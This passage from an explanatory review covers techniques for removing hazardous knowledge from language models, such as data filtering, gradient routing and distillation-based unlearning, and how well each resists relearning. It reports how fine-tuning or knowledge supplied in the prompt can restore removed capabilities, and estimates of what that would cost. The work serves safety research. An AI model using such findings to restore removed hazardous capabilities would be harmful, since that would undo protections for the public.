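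This method blocks no gradients. The always-on neurons learn from every article, but each new article also disturbs what they have learned. An article's sinks are on for only a small part of training, so a fact that appears nowhere else survives better in them. Once the sinks store that fact, training no longer pushes the other neurons to learn it. Facts that many articles repeat end up in the always-on neurons.

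To remove an article, Ghosal and colleagues switched off its sinks and switched on those of the most similar other article. The model then mostly lost the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared in other articles, much like a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

They ran a relearning test on a different model, which had learned all seven Harry Potter books with a single set of sinks. They turned those sinks off, fine-tuned the model on part of the books, and measured the loss on the rest. The loss fell at nearly the same rate as in a model that had never seen the books. In a standard model treated with negative preference optimisation, ten steps were enough to undo the unlearning.

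These tests all masked the sinks, so someone with the model file could switch the right ones back on. Ghosal and colleagues mention permanently zeroing them instead, but that would be hard to do for many articles. Each neuron in the Wikipedia model's pool is a sink for about 75,000 articles, and removing one article would zero 1 in 80 of the pool's neurons. After 55 removals, half of the pool would be gone, along with half of the sinks of every remaining article.

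The method is also badly suited to removing a skill such as programming, because it keeps whatever many sources have in common, and models learn to program from many sources. A developer could treat all code as one source, as the researchers did with the books, but would have to decide to do so before training begins.

### Skills that overlap, and later training

Gradient routing controls where a model learns something, but it can't make two skills independent. Much of what a model needs for designing a pathogen is ordinary biology, which it will learn in its shared weights from ordinary biology texts. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one of two entangled capabilities may necessarily harm the other, and hope only that routing lessens the harm. SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine and related subjects gives a rough idea of the harm in one small model. Shilov and colleagues also expect that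 a user could supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, as with models trained on filtered data.

No one has tested what happens to the separation when developers turn such a model into an assistant. This step usually involves further training on instructions and human feedback, and if that training touches on virology, the shared weights could learn some of it. Deleting the module first would prevent the training from drawing on it, but the developer would then have to repeat the training for every version. Leaving the module on would require only one round of training, but the shared weights might learn to reproduce the module's contents. A relearning test before and after this stage would show how much of the separation survives. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

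## Filtering the data or distilling into a new network

Gradient routing still trains the model on the forget data, and some of what it learned may remain in the weights that are kept. To avoid inheriting such weights, a developer can filter the forget data out of the training set and train a model on the rest, or unlearn the capability in an existing model and then distil that model into a new network. The new network starts from random weights and learns only to copy the old one's outputs.

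### Learning from nothing

A model trained on filtered data never had the capability, but it can still learn it from fine-tuning on the forget data, which contains the missing material. It already has much of the knowledge it needs to do so. For example, a model trained without medicine knows English and a good deal of chemistry, so it only has to learn the medicine. Apart from what it picked up from documents that the filter missed, everything it gains is new learning, so its learning speed is the natural standard for judging a removal.

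A model can also be slower than this standard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained language models on educational web pages after removing the most medical fifth of the text. In some runs they also took one step of gradient ascent on removed medical documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of a model trained on everything. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

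| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with gradient ascent during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took 20 times as long after gradient ascent during training as after filtering alone. Training against a subject can make it harder to learn, so a slow return doesn't prove that a model has less knowledge of it than one never trained on the data. Every model eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest one had trained on.

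Loss at the end of training poorly predicted how well a model resisted relearning. Glarou and Jaggi trained 113-million-parameter models in which the two kinds of update either shared one set of optimiser averages or had separate ones. Loss on PubMed ended 11.0 above the unfiltered model's with shared averages and 0.5 above with separate ones, but relearning took about equally long in both cases.

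The filtered models relearned suspiciously fast, in a hundred thousand tokens. That is perhaps a few dozen journal articles, too few to teach a model much medicine. The unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so the filtered models may have caught up mostly by adapting to the style of journal articles.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data for much larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to keep them from gaining knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. They trained each model from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science.

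The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90% of the total, stay in the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier classifies the remaining documents as ones to keep or remove.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, about 8% of the web text and 9% of the later text. The weak filter also removes every flagged document from the web text, but it uses the classifier on the later text and keeps nearly half of the documents flagged there. Building and running the full two-stage filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

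| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25% on the hazardous questions, so the filtered models show almost no hazardous knowledge when they can't compare the options. Their higher multiple-choice scores may come partly from clues in the options. On the full WMDP-Bio set, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues probably remain. The weak filter's gain on the four general tests comes almost entirely from one, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

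For the relearning test, they fine-tuned the models for two epochs on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as existing post-training safeguards. The test was demanding because WMDP-Bio's questions came from the same collection of papers. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

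Filtering does little when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models lacked the knowledge themselves but answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A user with a search tool could exploit the same weakness wherever the information is easy to find.

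They also doubt that filtering works for tendencies such as toxicity. Models trained on data with toxic text removed did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small part of its training data.

### What the filter misses

The list of terms caught 98% of hazardous documents (its recall). On a test set based on scientific papers, 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision), and this fell to 44% once the set included web pages. O'Brien and colleagues accepted the many false alarms to avoid missing hazardous documents.

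The recall figure is less reassuring for web text than for papers, because the web pages in the test set came from documents that the list had already flagged. The test therefore could not include a hazardous page that the list had missed. For the same reason, the 44% does not estimate precision on the web as a whole.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how labelling errors affect filtering. The study removed medicine from the training data of language models and, in some runs, flipped a share of the labels at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filtering much less effective, though added errors did less harm when the classifier was already poor. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold, which removes more of the medical text but hurts performance on everything else. Lowering the threshold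 works best for large models with plenty of training.

Filtering by document is also coarse, since the filter has to keep or remove a whole article even if only two of its sentences are medical. Rathi and Radford therefore also filtered individual tokens. When they removed whole documents, their 1.8-billion-parameter model had the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. When they removed medical tokens instead, the loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. As the compute ratios that Roland and colleagues use, these are about 0.03 and 0.00014.

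Most of that advantage disappeared under fine-tuning. To match the unfiltered model, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much. The token-filtered model therefore needed about nine times as much text as the document-filtered one, rather than the more than 200 times suggested by the losses before fine-tuning.

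Filtering's advantage of only 1.5 times over unlearning is also hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies removed different subjects from models of different sizes, compared filtering with different unlearning methods, and measured recovery differently, one by loss and the other by accuracy. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most.

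### What it costs to put the knowledge back

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how much further training it takes to recover a capability that filtering removed. A protein language model reads a protein as a string of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the data.

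Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations by 0.124 on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged on others. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then brought the models back to about the level of the unfiltered ones. On one group of held-out viral proteins, this took 0.3–0.4 exaFLOPs (1 exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1–4.6 at 650 million and 14–24 at 3 billion. The last range corresponds to $47–79 of rented computing time and very roughly 0.25–0.4% of the original training compute.

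They estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100. They treat a training run of 305 million tokens as enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe the same run as a test that their models resisted.

The estimate also assumes that someone already has suitable fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining it may be the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Data on viral proteins is much easier to obtain, because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues did find one result that favors restricting access to data. When they filtered out only some virus families, a 650-million-parameter model did worse mainly on those families, so it had learned little about them from the other viruses. For the same reason, a filter that misses a family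 would leave most of the model's knowledge of that family intact.

Whether filtering holds up better in larger models depends on whether the fine-tuning needed to regain the removed capability is measured in tokens or as a share of the original training. Rathi and Radford, who gave larger models more training data, found that larger models need less fine-tuning as a share of their original training. Maiwald and colleagues, who gave every size the same amount of data, found that larger models need more. In the table from Glarou and Jaggi, filtered models of every size need about 0.1 million tokens, so the share falls mostly because the larger models had more original training.

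The absolute token counts vary even more, so a certifier can't use any of them as a general threshold. Filtered models caught up after training on 0.1 million tokens of medical articles, 85 million tokens of biology in the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, and about a billion tokens of viral proteins.

None of these models had more than 7 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a capability from the few examples a filter misses or from a few in the prompt.

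### Copying the outputs of an unlearned model

Filtering requires a developer to label the whole training set and retrain from scratch. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the labelling. They first show why the network they distill into has to start from fresh weights.

They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. Then they trained the first model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages. The quantity they minimised is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a text $x$ and possible next tokens $y$ is

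$$\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{copy}}(y\mid x)}$$

Training made the two models' predictions nearly the same. A second copy learned from the same predictions but started from random weights.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, at ten learning rates, and kept the best result at each point. The copy with the old weights relearned Korean much faster than the reference model, although the two had behaved almost identically before fine-tuning. The copy with fresh weights relearned it at about the reference model's speed. They got the same result when they removed multiplication and division, but not addition and subtraction, from a 300-million-parameter model.

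If an engineer zeroes only neuron C's write-out weights in the toy layer, the old detector, (−1, 4), stays in the file but no longer affects the outputs. A fresh student network trained only on those outputs would get exactly the same training if the detector were different, so it can't learn what the detector was.

A developer normally has no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next used unlearned models as teachers. They tried gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU as the unlearning methods. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about the loss of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, and hardly changed the loss on English. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the reference model. The unlearning had used labels for less than 0.01% of the training data.

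The student's quality depends on how well unlearning worked on its teacher. On arithmetic, MaxEnt left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the kept operations and 1.3% on the removed ones. RMU left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student.

### Traces in the teacher's outputs

A teacher's outputs can contain knowledge that is not apparent from its loss. Suppose an unlearned teacher assigns a probability of 28% to the right answer to a four-option question and 24% to each wrong one. Its loss on the question is 1.27, close to the 1.39 of pure guessing, but the right answer still has the highest probability. A student that matches these probabilities will also rank the right answer first.

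Information theory gives a limit here. Let $Y$ be a removed fact, $X$ the text used for distillation, $O$ the teacher's outputs on that text and $S$ the student's final weights. If the student's random starting weights are independent of $Y$, then

$$I(S;Y)\le I(X,O;Y)$$

The student can't contain more information about the fact than the distillation text and the teacher's outputs do together. If neither contains any, the student meets Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. The experiments don't guarantee this, because half of the distillation text in the language test was Korean, but the students' slow relearning suggests that they picked up little of the removed information. A developer who wanted the guarantee would have to keep the forget data out of the distillation text, which brings back the labelling problem.

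### Adding noise before distilling

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the old weights only partly. Their method, UNDO, unlearns the capability, mixes the resulting weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$, and uses distillation to repair the damaged copy:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, plus a little noise. At $\alpha=\beta=1$, none of the old weight remains. Distillation stopped once the copy had regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the training data.

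Their robustness measure is 0 for a model that relearns as easily as after unlearning alone and 1 for a model that resists relearning as well as the reference model. In the language test, robustness rose roughly linearly with the amount of distillation. In arithmetic, it rose little until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. An $\alpha$ of 0.6 needed about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The strongest setting matched the reference model with 60–80% of the compute needed to train it from scratch.

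That last saving may be smaller than it looks, because Lee and colleagues measured compute by counting training steps. By the usual estimate, a training step takes about six operations per parameter per token, and running a teacher of the same size adds two more. A distillation step therefore takes a third more compute than an ordinary one, which raises the 60–80% figure to about 80–107%, so at full strength UNDO mainly saves labelling.

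The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. Shrinking deletes no information, since dividing every weight by $1-\alpha$ would restore the old values exactly. The resistance in that case must therefore come from the distillation, which rewrites weights that no longer work properly.

The results were weaker on a real language model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but could afford to distil on only 300 million. The table gives its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, after distillation:

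| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At 0.6, which had worked well in the small models, Gemma did no better than guessing. At 0.25, it relearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone, but other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short distillation. If Gemma needed the same 20–35% of its original data as the small models did, distillation would take 400–700 billion tokens, over a thousand times what they used.

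Developers often already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the capability first would add little cost. But every student in these experiments had the same architecture as its teacher, so the method is still untested with smaller students.
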